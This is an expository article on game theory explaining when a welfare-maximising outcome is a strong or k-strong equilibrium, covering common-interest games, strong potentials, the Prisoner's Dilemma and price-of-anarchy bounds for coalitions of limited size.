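# When a welfare-maximising outcome is a strong or coalition-proof equilibrium

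## Finite games and stability against groups

A strong equilibrium is an outcome that no group of players can leave together in a way that benefits every member. A welfare-maximising outcome is one that maximises the sum of the players' payoffs. In some games such an outcome is also a strong equilibrium, but in others a few players can gain by abandoning it at the expense of the rest.

### Games, profiles and payoffs

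A finite game has a finite set of players, $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, and each player $i$ has a finite set of actions $A_i$. A profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ lists one action for every player, and player $i$'s payoff function $u_i$ assigns a number to every profile. The players choose simultaneously, and each prefers a higher payoff. Computer scientists often work with costs instead of payoffs, so lower is better and the inequalities are reversed.

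Players may also randomise. A mixed profile gives each player a probability distribution over their own actions, and the players draw independently. If $x_i(a_i)$ is the probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$, player $i$'s expected payoff is

$$u_i(x) = \sum_{a} u_i(a)\, x_1(a_1) \cdots x_n(a_n),$$

where the sum runs over all pure profiles $a$. A correlated profile is more general: it is a probability distribution over whole profiles, so that one player's draw can depend on another's. The word "profile" on its own means a pure one.

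The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Formally, $s$ is a Nash equilibrium if $u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \le u_i(s)$ for every player $i$ and every action $t_i$, where $s_{-i}$ is the actions of everyone except $i$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

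Nash equilibrium deliberately leaves out groups. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, based the theory on "the absence of coalitions", with each participant acting independently. The Nobel Prize (2005) scientific background for the economics award credits Nash with proving that every game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Without randomising, a game may have no equilibrium. For example, if one player wins by matching the other's coin and the other wins by avoiding a match, one of them always wants to switch.

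The first of two ways to judge an outcome for the players as a whole is Pareto efficiency. A profile is Pareto efficient if no other profile makes some player better off and nobody worse off. It is weakly Pareto efficient, a weaker condition, if no other profile makes every player strictly better off. Mutual defection is not even weakly Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation gives both players 3 instead of 1. The other three cells of the table are Pareto efficient, including the two in which only one player defects.

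The second is social welfare, the sum of all payoffs:

$$W(s) = \sum_{i \in N} u_i(s).$$

The sum of payoffs $W$ is 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, so mutual cooperation maximises welfare. Adding payoffs assumes that they share a common unit. If the row player's payoffs were all ten times as large, the maximum would move to the cell where row defects and column cooperates, with a total of 50, although neither player's ranking of the four outcomes would have changed. Equilibria depend only on how each player's own payoffs compare with one another, so a change of units does not affect them. Any theorem linking $W$ to stability therefore has to use some relation between different players' payoffs.

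Some fields also use an objective other than the sum. For example, *Strong Price of Anarchy*, by Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, defines the social cost in its scheduling games as the load on the busiest machine.

### Aumann's strong equilibrium

The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959. A coalition is any non-empty set of players $S$, from one player up to all of them. Let $t_S$ be a joint choice of actions by the members of $S$, and let $s_{-S}$ be the actions of everyone else at $s$. The coalition has a profitable deviation from $s$ if some $t_S$ satisfies

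$$u_i(t_S, s_{-S}) > u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

A profile is a strong equilibrium if no coalition has a deviation that makes all its members better off. Since single players count as coalitions, every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Strong equilibrium is more demanding because, with ten players, there are 1,023 coalitions to check instead of ten individuals. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by jointly leaving its only Nash equilibrium.

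A $k$-strong equilibrium is a profile from which no coalition of at most $k$ players has a profitable deviation. This is Nash equilibrium when $k = 1$ and Aumann's strong equilibrium when $k = n$, and raising $k$ can remove equilibria but never add them.

Andelman and colleagues give an example in which an assignment resists every coalition except the one containing all players. Three players each have one job to run, and there are three machines. Each job has a home machine, where it adds a tiny load $\varepsilon$; on either of the others it adds a load of 1. A player's cost is the total load on the machine they use. Suppose job 1 is on machine 3, job 2 on machine 1 and job 3 on machine 2, so each player's cost is 1. A player who moves home alone shares the machine with another job and has a cost of $1 + \varepsilon$. Two players cannot both gain by moving, because the third still occupies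 the home machine of one of them. If all three move home, each has a cost of only $\varepsilon$. The original assignment is therefore 2-strong but not 3-strong, and the same construction with $m$ machines and $m$ jobs resists every coalition of up to $m - 1$ players.

A stricter concept also rules out deviations that help some coalition members and hurt none. Van Megen, Facchini and colleagues (1996), in *Strong Nash Equilibria and the Potential Maximizer*, define a strictly strong equilibrium as a profile at which every joint deviation by a coalition either leaves all its members' payoffs unchanged or makes at least one member worse off. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, call the same requirement "super strong".

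This difference in how ties are treated can determine whether an equilibrium exists. Andelman and colleagues give another example with three jobs of size 1 and two identical machines. In every Nash equilibrium, two jobs share a machine at a cost of 2 each, and the third runs alone at a cost of 1. These profiles are all strong equilibria, but none is strictly strong, because if one of the two sharing jobs moves to the other machine, its own cost stays at 2 while the cost of the job it left falls to 1.

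The only member who gains from this deviation is the one who does not change action. Aumann's definition requires every member to gain, so a coalition can drop the members who keep their old actions and the rest will still gain. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (2026), in *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games*, therefore identify a deviating coalition with the set of players whose actions change. This simplification does not work for the strictly strong version, because dropping a member who keeps their old action may remove the only one who gains.

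In the same three-job example, it matters whether a coalition may randomise. Suppose the two sharers each stay put with probability 3/4 and cross over with probability 1/4, independently. Each then expects a load of 1.75 when staying and 2.25 when crossing, for an average of 1.875, which is below 2. A coalition can therefore gain from a mixed deviation even at a pure strong equilibrium, because the plain definition above considers only pure deviations. This cannot happen at a Nash equilibrium, since a lone player who gains from a mixture must also gain from at least one of the actions in it.

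### What the definition takes for granted

The inequality above holds the outsiders' strategies $s_{-S}$ fixed while the coalition deviates. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann 1960) words this assumption as the remaining players "play as they did" before. This is the natural extension of Nash's test, in which only the deviator changes strategy, and it suits a game that people play once and simultaneously. It is less natural where outsiders can see the deviation and respond to it.

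Aumann was mainly interested in that second situation. He calls an outcome acceptable if, for every coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all getting more than they already have. His main theorem concerns the "supergame", in which the players repeat a game endlessly and care about their average payoff. He proved that the payoffs at acceptable outcomes of the original game are the same as the payoffs at strong equilibria of the supergame. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Either player can hold a defector to 1 by defecting too, and the pair cannot both get more than 3, since no outcome has a total above 6. So the payoffs (3, 3) are acceptable, and a strong equilibrium of the supergame supports them even though a single round has no strong equilibrium.

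Members of the coalition must also be able to find one another and agree on a joint plan without outsiders hearing. Braggion and colleagues report the common criticism that the concept allows unlimited private communication. The $k$-strong version is partly a reply to this, because in many practical situations only small groups can form. A profile that passes the test with unlimited communication also passes with less, so the assumption makes a positive result more secure. A failure is less informative, because the coalition that would deviate might never have met.

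Strong equilibrium also doesn't require that a deviating group's members would keep their agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a joint move from mutual defection to cooperation counts as a profitable deviation, although each player could then do better still by defecting for a payoff of 5. Strong equilibrium is a non-cooperative concept, so it starts from individual strategies, yet it treats the group's agreement as binding, as cooperative game theory does. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider the requirement "too strong" for this reason. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) proposes the best-known remedy, coalition-proof equilibrium, which has to withstand only those group deviations that are themselves safe from further deviations within the group.

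The definition is lenient in that a coalition's deviation counts only if every member's own payoff rises, and members cannot compensate each other. Moving from mutual defection to the cell with payoffs 5 and 0 raises the pair's total from 2 to 5, but the cooperator loses, so the move does not count. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) discusses a "sum-strong" alternative, under which no coalition can raise its total payoff by deviating. Every pure profile that passes this test maximises welfare, since otherwise all the players together could move to a profile with a higher total. Aumann's definition does not guarantee that a strong equilibrium maximises $W$.

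### From efficiency to welfare

Every strong equilibrium is weakly Pareto efficient. Suppose $s$ is a strong equilibrium and some other profile $t$ gives every player strictly more. The set of all players is a coalition with no outsiders to hold fixed, so it can move to $t$. That would be a profitable deviation, which contradicts the assumption that $s$ is strong. The same reasoning applies to every smaller coalition once the outsiders' actions are given, and Braggion and colleagues define a strong equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium that is weakly Pareto efficient for each coalition.

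A strong equilibrium is guaranteed to be only weakly Pareto efficient. Suppose one player chooses between the payoffs (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the other has no choice to make. The first option is a strong equilibrium because the player who chooses gains nothing by switching, even though switching would give the other player one more unit of payoff. A strong equilibrium can therefore fall short of maximum welfare. A strictly strong equilibrium excludes this case because it must also withstand changes by the coalition of all players that help one player at no cost to the other, so it is fully Pareto efficient.

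A finite game always has a welfare-maximising profile, because it has only $|A_1| \times \cdots \times |A_n|$ profiles and at least one of them must have the largest total payoff. Such a profile is strongly Pareto efficient, since a change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would raise the total. Any coalition that gains by deviating must therefore leave out at least one player, and it may consist of a single player.

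Whether such a threat exists can depend on a single number, such as the price of a link in a network game that Andelman and colleagues analyse. Each player can buy links to other players at a price of $\alpha$ each, and also incurs a cost equal to the sum of its distances to all other players, counted in links. The welfare maximiser is the network with the lowest total cost.

- If $\alpha$ is below 1, the best network links every pair of players directly, and it is a strong equilibrium.
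- If $\alpha$ is at least 2, the best network is a star around one central player. It is a strong equilibrium when the outer players buy the links.
- If $\alpha$ lies strictly between 1 and 2, linking every pair is still best in total, but with three or more players a buyer gains by dropping a link: this saves $\alpha$ and lengthens one distance by a single step.

In the middle range, with seven or more players, no profile is a strong equilibrium, and deviations by at most three players are enough to rule every profile out. Any three players with no links among themselves can form a triangle by buying one link each. Each then pays less than 2 and shortens their distances by at least 2 in total. Networks dense enough to contain no such trio have links that their buyers would rather drop. However, 2-strong equilibria exist for any number of players.

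In *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, Gogoi (2026) starts with the general question of whether a coalition whose members all gain can destabilise a socially optimal outcome. Every finite game has a welfare-maximising outcome, so the question is when that outcome is a strong equilibrium.

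## Why the welfare maximiser is strong when players share one objective

In a common-interest game, all players have the same payoff function. The welfare maximiser is then always a strong equilibrium, however many players there are and however complicated their payoffs. The proof has three premises:

1. Some profile $s^*$ has the highest value of $W$.
2. No coalition can raise $W$ by deviating from $s^*$.
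3. Every profitable deviation raises $W$.

A profitable deviation from $s^*$ would have to raise $W$. Since $s^*$ maximises $W$, no coalition has a profitable deviation.

The first two premises hold in every finite game. A finite list of profiles must contain one with the largest $W$. When a coalition $S$ of any size switches to $t_S$, the resulting profile $(t_S, s^*_{-S})$ is also on the list, so its welfare is at most $W(s^*)$.

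The proof assumes that profitable deviations raise $W$. Whether they do depends on how the players' payoffs are related, and in many games they don't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2, but the other player loses 3, so $W$ falls from 6 to 5. Gogoi gives a graph-colouring game in which a coalition can profitably leave an optimum without changing $W$, because outsiders lose exactly as much as the members gain.

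### Strong potentials

The third premise amounts to the claim that $W$ is a strong potential. A function $P$ on profiles is a strong potential if

$$P(t_S, s_{-S}) > P(s)$$

whenever $t_S$ is a profitable deviation from $s$ by a coalition $S$. Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009), in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, credit the idea to Holzman and Law-Yone, who extended to coalitions an earlier method that Monderer and Shapley had used for single players. Harks and his co-authors work with costs, so their potential falls when a coalition gains.

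A strong potential must rise when every member of a deviating coalition gains, but it may also rise when some of them lose. In any finite game that has a strong potential, the profile with the highest potential is a strong equilibrium, by the same argument as above. This profile maximises welfare only if the potential and $W$ are highest at the same profile.

The definition applies to deviations from every profile, whereas the proof only needs those that start at $s^*$. This stronger requirement rules out cycles, which are sequences of profitable coalition deviations that return to their starting point. Harks and colleagues prove that a finite game has a strong potential exactly when it has no cycles. A strong potential rises with each profitable deviation, so a sequence of them cannot return to its starting point. Conversely, if there are no cycles, each profile's potential can be the length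 of the longest sequence of profitable deviations that ends there. Any further profitable deviation extends that sequence by one step, so the new profile has a higher potential.

Players who keep making profitable deviations in a game with a strong potential must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many profiles. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) points out that the last profile in such a sequence is a strong equilibrium. Not every game has a strong potential. *Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games* (2018) gives a weighted graph-colouring game in which profitable deviations form a cycle.

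### Payoffs that rise with one objective

In a common-interest game with $n$ players and payoff function $u$, the sum of payoffs is $W = n u$. Any deviation that benefits a coalition raises $u$ and therefore $W$, so the third premise holds.

The maximiser is also strictly strong. Because the players share one objective, any deviation either leaves every player's payoff unchanged or makes every player worse off, so no coalition can make even one of its members better off.

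Players don't need to have identical payoffs for the proof to work. Suppose each player's payoff is a strictly increasing function of one shared objective $f$:

$$u_i(s) = g_i(f(s)), \quad \text{with every } g_i \text{ strictly increasing.}$$

An example is business partners who divide a profit in fixed shares. One may receive 70% and another 30%, but neither can gain unless the total profit rises. A profitable deviation by any coalition therefore raises $f$. It also raises $W$, which is a sum of strictly increasing functions of $f$, so the same profiles maximise $f$ and $W$.

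This version avoids the problem with units that affects sums of payoffs in general. Multiplying one partner's payoffs by ten changes that partner's $g_i$ but keeps it strictly increasing, so the maximisers stay the same. The result depends on all players ranking the profiles in the same order, including ties.

Engineers can design systems, such as robot fleets, in which every agent has the same objective $W$ to maximise. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies such systems. It defines a $k$-strong equilibrium as a profile at which no coalition of at most $k$ agents can raise $W$. In these games, this agrees with the usual definition, because a coalition's members gain exactly when $W$ rises. The paper proves that a $k$-strong equilibrium exists for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, because the optimum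 is always one.

If a designer allows only some coalitions to deviate, such as pairs of agents with a communication link, the optimum is still an equilibrium because it resists all coalitions. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues note in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) that an equilibrium exists for every set of permitted coalitions.

The proof also works for costs. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to congestion games, in which players choose resources, such as roads, that become slower as more players use them. If every player tries to minimise the total delay, the profile with the lowest total delay is $k$-strong for every $k$.

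### Randomised deviations

A coalition can sometimes gain by randomising even at a pure strong equilibrium, as in the earlier example with three jobs and two machines. *Pay or Play* (2013) describes a class of games in which every pure Nash equilibrium is strong against pure deviations, but some of these equilibria are not strong against mixed deviations.

This cannot happen at the maximiser of a shared objective. From here on, let $W$ stand for the shared objective itself. Suppose a coalition $S$ chooses each joint action $t_S$ with probability $\tau(t_S)$, while everyone else stays at $s^*$. The expected value of the objective is then

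$$\sum_{t_S} \tau(t_S)\, W(t_S, s^*_{-S}) \le W(s^*),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This calculation does not assume that the members randomise independently, so it covers both mixed and correlated deviations.

The result still holds if the players' payoffs are different increasing functions of $W$, even though such players may disagree about which lotteries are worth taking. At $s^*$ every player gets their highest possible payoff, so no lottery can give any of them more on average.

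The equilibrium itself can also be random. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their part of it. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2018), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, set out two versions that take coalitions into account:

- In a strong correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Moreno and Wooders, a coalition's members may agree to share their recommendations and make their joint action depend on them. No such plan can raise every member's expected payoff.
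- In a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, the coalition has to choose its joint action, or a distribution over joint actions, without using the recommendations. Again, no such choice can benefit every member.

Neither kind of equilibrium is guaranteed to exist in every game. But in a common-interest game, a distribution that always recommends $s^*$ satisfies both definitions, and so does one that draws at random from several maximisers. No other distribution satisfies either definition, because the players could all ignore the mediator and play $s^*$ for a higher expected payoff.

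### Only the maximisers are strong

The converse also holds for pure profiles. Every strong equilibrium is weakly Pareto efficient, but in a common-interest game any profile with $W(s) < W(s^*)$ is worse than $s^*$ for every player, so it cannot be a strong equilibrium. The strong equilibria of a common-interest game are therefore exactly its welfare maximisers.

The converse requires every player's payoff to be strictly increasing in the shared objective. In the earlier example with payoffs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the first player's payoff is the same in both profiles, and both are strong equilibria. With flat payoffs, the maximiser is still strong, but other profiles can be strong equilibria too.

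If there are several maximisers, all are strong equilibria, and the proof gives no way to choose between them. For example, two players who want to meet may be equally happy at either of two places. Meeting at either place is a strong equilibrium, but the players will miss each other if they go to different places. Strong equilibrium assumes that a coalition can agree on a joint plan, which would solve this problem, but Nash equilibrium does not require such agreement.

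### What smaller coalitions leave behind

When only small groups can coordinate, players can get stuck at a much worse profile. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1. The shared objective is 10 if they all choose 1, 4 if they all choose 0, and 0 otherwise:

$$W(111) = 10, \quad W(000) = 4, \quad W = 0 \text{ at the other six profiles.}$$

At 000, the objective falls from 4 to 0 if one or two players switch. All three have to switch together to reach 10, so 000 is 2-strong but not strong. The other six profiles are not Nash equilibria, because at each of them one player can switch to reach 000 or 111. The only strong equilibrium is therefore 111.

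The $k$-strong price of anarchy measures how bad such a profile can be. Ferguson and colleagues define it, for an objective that is never negative, as

$$\text{SPoA}_k = \frac{\text{lowest } W \text{ at any } k\text{-strong equilibrium}}{\text{highest } W \text{ at any profile}}.$$

The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. In the three-player example it is 0.4 for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, and 1 for $k = 3$. It never falls as $k$ rises, because allowing larger coalitions can only remove equilibria. Papers about costs usually divide the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost, so their ratios are at least 1 and lower is better.

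The ratio depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every value in the example raises the ratio from 0.4 to 14/20, or 0.7, without changing anyone's incentives. The measure is therefore most useful when zero has a clear meaning, such as no completed tasks.

Unless all players can coordinate, an equilibrium of an arbitrary common-interest game may have welfare far below the maximum. With any number of players $n$, let the objective be 10 if everyone chooses 1, $\varepsilon > 0$ if everyone chooses 0, and 0 otherwise. The profile in which everyone chooses 0 resists every coalition of up to $n - 1$ players, but its value $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. A useful bound therefore requires an assumption about how actions combine to produce welfare.

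### Linear programs for resource allocation games

In a resource allocation game, each player chooses a set of resources, or tasks, from those available to them. Each resource $r$ has a value $v_r \ge 0$, and its contribution to welfare depends on how many players choose it:

$$W(s) = \sum_r v_r\, w(|s|_r),$$

where $|s|_r$ is the number of players using resource $r$. In a covering game, $w$ is 1 if at least one player uses the resource and 0 if nobody does. For example, a group of cameras may try to watch as many places as possible, with no benefit from watching the same place twice.

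Ferguson and colleagues bound the price of anarchy for all of these infinitely many games by turning the search for the worst one into a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Let $q$ be the worst $k$-strong equilibrium of a game and $s^*$ its optimum.

1. Remove all of each player's actions except the ones they take at $q$ and at $s^*$. The profile $q$ is still $k$-strong, because players have fewer ways to deviate, and the ratio between the two profiles is unchanged.
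2. For every coalition $S$ of at most $k$ players, equilibrium requires $W(q) \ge W(s^*_S, q_{-S})$. Add these inequalities together for all coalitions of the same size. This leaves only $k$ inequalities. With 20 players and $k = 10$, ten inequalities replace 616,665.
3. Label each resource by three numbers: $e$ players use it only at $q$, $x$ players use it at both profiles, and $o$ players use it only at $s^*$. Let $\theta(e, x, o)$ be the total value of the resources with that label.
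4. Choose the values $\theta$ to make $W(s^*)$ as large as possible while keeping $W(q) = 1$ and satisfying the $k$ inequalities. If the largest possible value is $M$, the guaranteed ratio is $1/M$.

The labels make the problem linear. At $q$, a resource has $e + x$ users, and at $s^*$ it has $o + x$. If a deviating coalition contains $a$ of the players who use the resource only at $q$ and $b$ of those who use it only at $s^*$, then the resource has $e + x + b - a$ users after the deviation. The number of coalitions of size $j$ for which this happens is

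$$\binom{e}{a}\binom{o}{b}\binom{n-e-o}{j-a-b}.$$

Each term in the inequalities is therefore a fixed number multiplied by $\theta$. The number of labels grows roughly as $n^3$, and with 20 players there are 1,770. This is much easier to handle than the full set of possible games.

Ferguson and his co-authors show that the bound is tight, meaning that some game attains it. Adding the inequalities together could have made it too pessimistic, because the sum can hold even when the inequality for one coalition fails. To rule this out, they build a symmetric game from a solution of the linear program, with resources arranged in rings and players placed around them in every possible order. All coalitions of the same size then have the same effect on welfare, so the summed inequality holds exactly when each individual one does.

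### How much larger coalitions help

For covering games the linear program has a simple solution:

$$\text{SPoA}_k = \frac{n-1}{2n-k-1}.$$

This is 1/2 when players can only deviate alone and 1 when they can all deviate together, matching the two endpoints that Ferguson and colleagues report.

A game with three players and nine tasks of equal value shows where the formula comes from. Each of the six ordered pairs of players has one shared task, which the first player covers with their equilibrium action and the second covers with their optimal action. Each player also has one private task, which they cover only with their optimal action. The players therefore cover the six shared tasks in equilibrium and all nine tasks at the optimum.

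- If one player switches, they abandon two tasks that nobody else has taken over and gain one private task, so the total falls by 1.
- If two players switch, they abandon two tasks that should have passed to the third player and gain two private tasks, so the total stays the same.
- If all three switch, every shared task has a new owner, and they gain three private tasks.

The equilibrium is therefore 2-strong, and its ratio is 6/9, or 2/3, which matches the formula for $n = 3$ and $k = 2$. Small coalitions do badly because they give up tasks that outsiders would have to take over. As a coalition grows, its members take over more of these tasks from each other.

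The general version has the same structure. Let the shared tasks have a total value of 1 and the private tasks a total value of $z$, both spread evenly over the players. A coalition of size $j$ gains $jz/n$ by switching and loses

$$\frac{j(n-j)}{n(n-1)},$$

which is the value of the tasks that should pass from its members to outsiders. It therefore has no profitable deviation as long as $z \le (n-j)/(n-1)$. The strictest condition comes from the largest allowed coalition, with $j = k$. Setting $z = (n-k)/(n-1)$ makes the optimum worth $1 + z$, and the ratio $1/(1+z)$ is the formula above. No other choice of labels in the linear program gives a lower ratio.

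Researchers in distributed constraint optimisation study a different family of shared objectives, in which a team's reward is the sum of many local rewards, each depending on the actions of a few agents. They call a profile $k$-optimal if no group of at most $k$ agents can raise the total. When the agents share the reward, this is the same as a $k$-strong equilibrium. Pearce and Tambe gave the first guarantees on the quality of such profiles in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*.

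Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, give a general formula for these guarantees. If every reward is non-negative and depends on two agents, it simplifies to

$$\frac{k-1}{2n-k-1}$$

for $k$ from 2 to $n - 1$. With six agents and $k = 4$, for example, a $k$-optimal profile has at least 3/7 of the highest possible reward.

When rewards are pairwise, an outcome that no agent can improve alone isn't guaranteed to achieve any share of the maximum total reward. Suppose each pair of agents earns 1 if both choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. If everyone chooses 0, the total is zero and no agent can raise it alone, but any two agents can raise it by both switching to 1.

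The table gives the guaranteed share of the optimum for 20 players.

| Largest coalition, $k$ | Covering games | Pairwise rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.655 | 0.310 |
| 15 | 0.792 | 0.583 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, most of the improvement comes from the largest coalitions. Allowing groups of up to ten players raises the covering guarantee by 0.155, and increasing the limit from ten to twenty adds another 0.345. The improvement depends on the size of the coalition relative to the population. With 1,000 players and groups of up to ten, the covering guarantee is only 0.502.

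Knowing more about the rewards can raise the guarantee more than allowing larger coalitions does. With ten agents, pairwise rewards and $k = 3$, the basic guarantee is 12.5%. Bowring and colleagues show that it rises to 56.25% if the smallest possible reward is at least half the largest, partly because every profile then gives at least 50%. The pattern of connections also matters. With ten agents and $k = 4$, the guarantee is 20% if every pair shares a reward but 50% if the pairs that share rewards form a tree.

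A designer can also give the agents an objective other than $W$. For 20 players in a covering game, Ferguson and colleagues report that the best such objective raises the guarantee for lone deviators from 0.5 to about 0.632. By the formula above, agents who maximise $W$ itself need coalitions of nine to match that guarantee. But the strong equilibria are then the maximisers of the new objective, and these may not maximise $W$.

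Sharing the true objective can make the worst Nash equilibrium worse. In congestion games where each resource's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its number of users, the total delay at an equilibrium among selfish players can be up to 2.5 times the minimum. Ferguson and colleagues report that this worst-case ratio rises to 3 if every player tries to minimise the total delay. The best outcome is then always an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may also exist. Letting larger coalitions deviate rules out some of these, and the worst-case ratio falls as $k$ rises.

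### The cost of reaching a $k$-strong equilibrium

The proof that a maximiser exists does not give a practical way to find one. Finding one in resource allocation games is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A $k$-strong equilibrium is a possible compromise, since players can reach one by improving the objective in groups of at most $k$ players.

Ferguson and colleagues analyse a procedure in which every group of exactly $k$ players takes a turn. The group compares all its joint actions, with everyone else's actions fixed, and switches if it can raise $W$. The procedure ends when a full round passes without a change. Smaller groups don't need separate turns. If $k = 5$, for example, a deviation by two players is also a deviation by a group of five in which the other three keep their actions. Each switch raises $W$, so the players never return to an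 earlier profile and must stop after finitely many steps. If groups move in a random order instead, the players still reach a $k$-strong equilibrium with probability 1.

With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, a single round takes $\binom{n}{k} m^k$ evaluations of the objective. For 25 players with ten actions each, this is:

- 250 evaluations for $k = 1$;
- 30,000 for $k = 2$;
- about 5.3 billion for $k = 5$.

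Even confirming that a profile is $k$-strong by this method takes a full round.

The worst-case bound on the whole procedure looks less sensitive to $k$. Ferguson and his co-authors show that the number of evaluations is at most of the order of

$$m^n \left(\frac{m}{m-1}\right)^k.$$

With ten actions per player, going from $k = 1$ to $k = 5$ multiplies this bound by only about 1.5. But the factor $m^n$, the total number of profiles, is already enormous. The bound covers cases where small groups need a huge number of rounds, so it is a poor guide to the extra work in an ordinary case, where a few rounds may be enough.

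Larger groups also need more communication. *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2025) compares two standard algorithms for agents who exchange messages with their neighbours. When agents move alone, each step takes two rounds of messages, one to share current actions and one to compare possible gains. When they can move in pairs, each step takes five rounds, and the agents spend the first three finding partners and working out their best joint move.

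Welfare along the way matters too if the players may never reach an equilibrium. For resource allocation games with groups moving at random, Ferguson and colleagues show how to choose the frequency of each group size so that expected welfare, averaged over $T$ updates, is at least

$$\frac{T-1}{2T}\,\text{SPoA}_k\, W(s^*).$$

Over a long run this is about half of what the players are guaranteed at equilibrium.

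They also simulated games with 25 agents and 100 resources of random value. Each agent had between one and ten possible actions, and a resource's contribution to welfare first rose and then fell as more agents used it. They ran the simulation 100 times for each group size from one to five. After the same number of group moves, larger groups had higher welfare on average, and they also did better in the long run. Small groups needed fewer evaluations of the objective to reach moderate welfare, but larger groups reached the highest levels much more often.

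## Why the argument fails when interests differ

The proof for common-interest games fails when a coalition can gain while $W$ falls. This can happen when players' interests differ because, as Andelman and colleagues point out, a profitable deviation may lower the payoffs of players outside the coalition.

### Members' gains and outsiders' losses

Suppose a coalition $S$ deviates from $s$, so that the new profile is $t = (t_S, s_{-S})$. The change in welfare is the members' gain plus the change for everyone else:

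$$W(t) - W(s) = \sum_{i \in S} \big[u_i(t) - u_i(s)\big] + \sum_{j \notin S} \big[u_j(t) - u_j(s)\big].$$

Let $G$ be the first sum, which is the members' total gain, and let $L$ be the second sum with its sign reversed, which is the outsiders' total loss. The change in welfare is $G - L$.

In a profitable deviation every member gains, so $G > 0$. If $s$ is a welfare maximiser, $W$ cannot rise, so $G - L \le 0$. Together these give

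$$L \ge G > 0.$$

A coalition can therefore profit from leaving a welfare maximiser only if outsiders lose at least as much in total as the members gain. If no profitable deviation does that much harm, the maximiser is a strong equilibrium. Common-interest games are an extreme case, because outsiders gain whenever the members do, so the outsiders' total loss $L$ is negative.

The players cannot all gain by deviating together from a welfare maximiser, because there are no outsiders whose losses could offset their gains. The maximiser is therefore a strong equilibrium if no smaller coalition can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. In a two-player game, the only smaller coalitions are single players, so a welfare maximiser is a strong equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

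A coalition that contains nearly everyone can gain only a little per member on average. Suppose ten players have payoffs between 0 and 10, and nine of them jointly deviate from a welfare-maximising outcome. Total welfare cannot rise, so the nine together gain at most what the tenth loses. That is at most 10, or an average of about 1.1 each. In general, if payoffs span a range of $R$, a coalition of $k$ of the $n$ players gains at most $R(n-k)/k$ per member on average. This bound places little or no limit on small coalitions, because they have more outsiders to gain from.

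### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The table applies this accounting to every type of profile in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Starting profile | Deviation | Members' gain | Outsiders' loss | Change in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | One player defects | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| One cooperates | The cooperator defects | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Both defect | Both players cooperate | 4 | 0 | +4 |

Every profile has a profitable deviation, so the game has no strong equilibrium. The three deviations also form a cycle, from mutual cooperation to mutual defection and back. A game with such a cycle has no strong potential, so the proof would still fail if $W$ were replaced with another function.

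Correlated play doesn't help either, as Liu and colleagues prove for the same game with all payoffs divided by five. If a distribution over profiles ever has a player cooperate, that player can raise their expected payoff by always defecting. Certain mutual defection is therefore the only distribution from which no player gains by deviating alone, but both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to players who belong to several coalitions with incompatible aims. Here, each player gains by defecting alone but also by cooperating as part of the pair, so any remedy has to change the game or the stability requirement.

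The non-existence result depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* labels the payoffs $T$ for the temptation to defect alone, $R$ for the reward for mutual cooperation, $P$ for the punishment for mutual defection and $S$ for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. The three deviations in the table are profitable whenever $T > R > P > S$.

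Mutual cooperation maximises $W$ only if $R - S \ge T - R$, because a lone defector gains $T - R$ and the other player loses $R - S$. If $T$ were 7 instead of 5, the total would be 7 when one player defects and 6 when both cooperate, so the maximisers would be the two profiles with a single defector. These profiles aren't stable either, because the cooperator gains 1 by defecting, which lowers the other player's payoff by 6.

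### The pairing game

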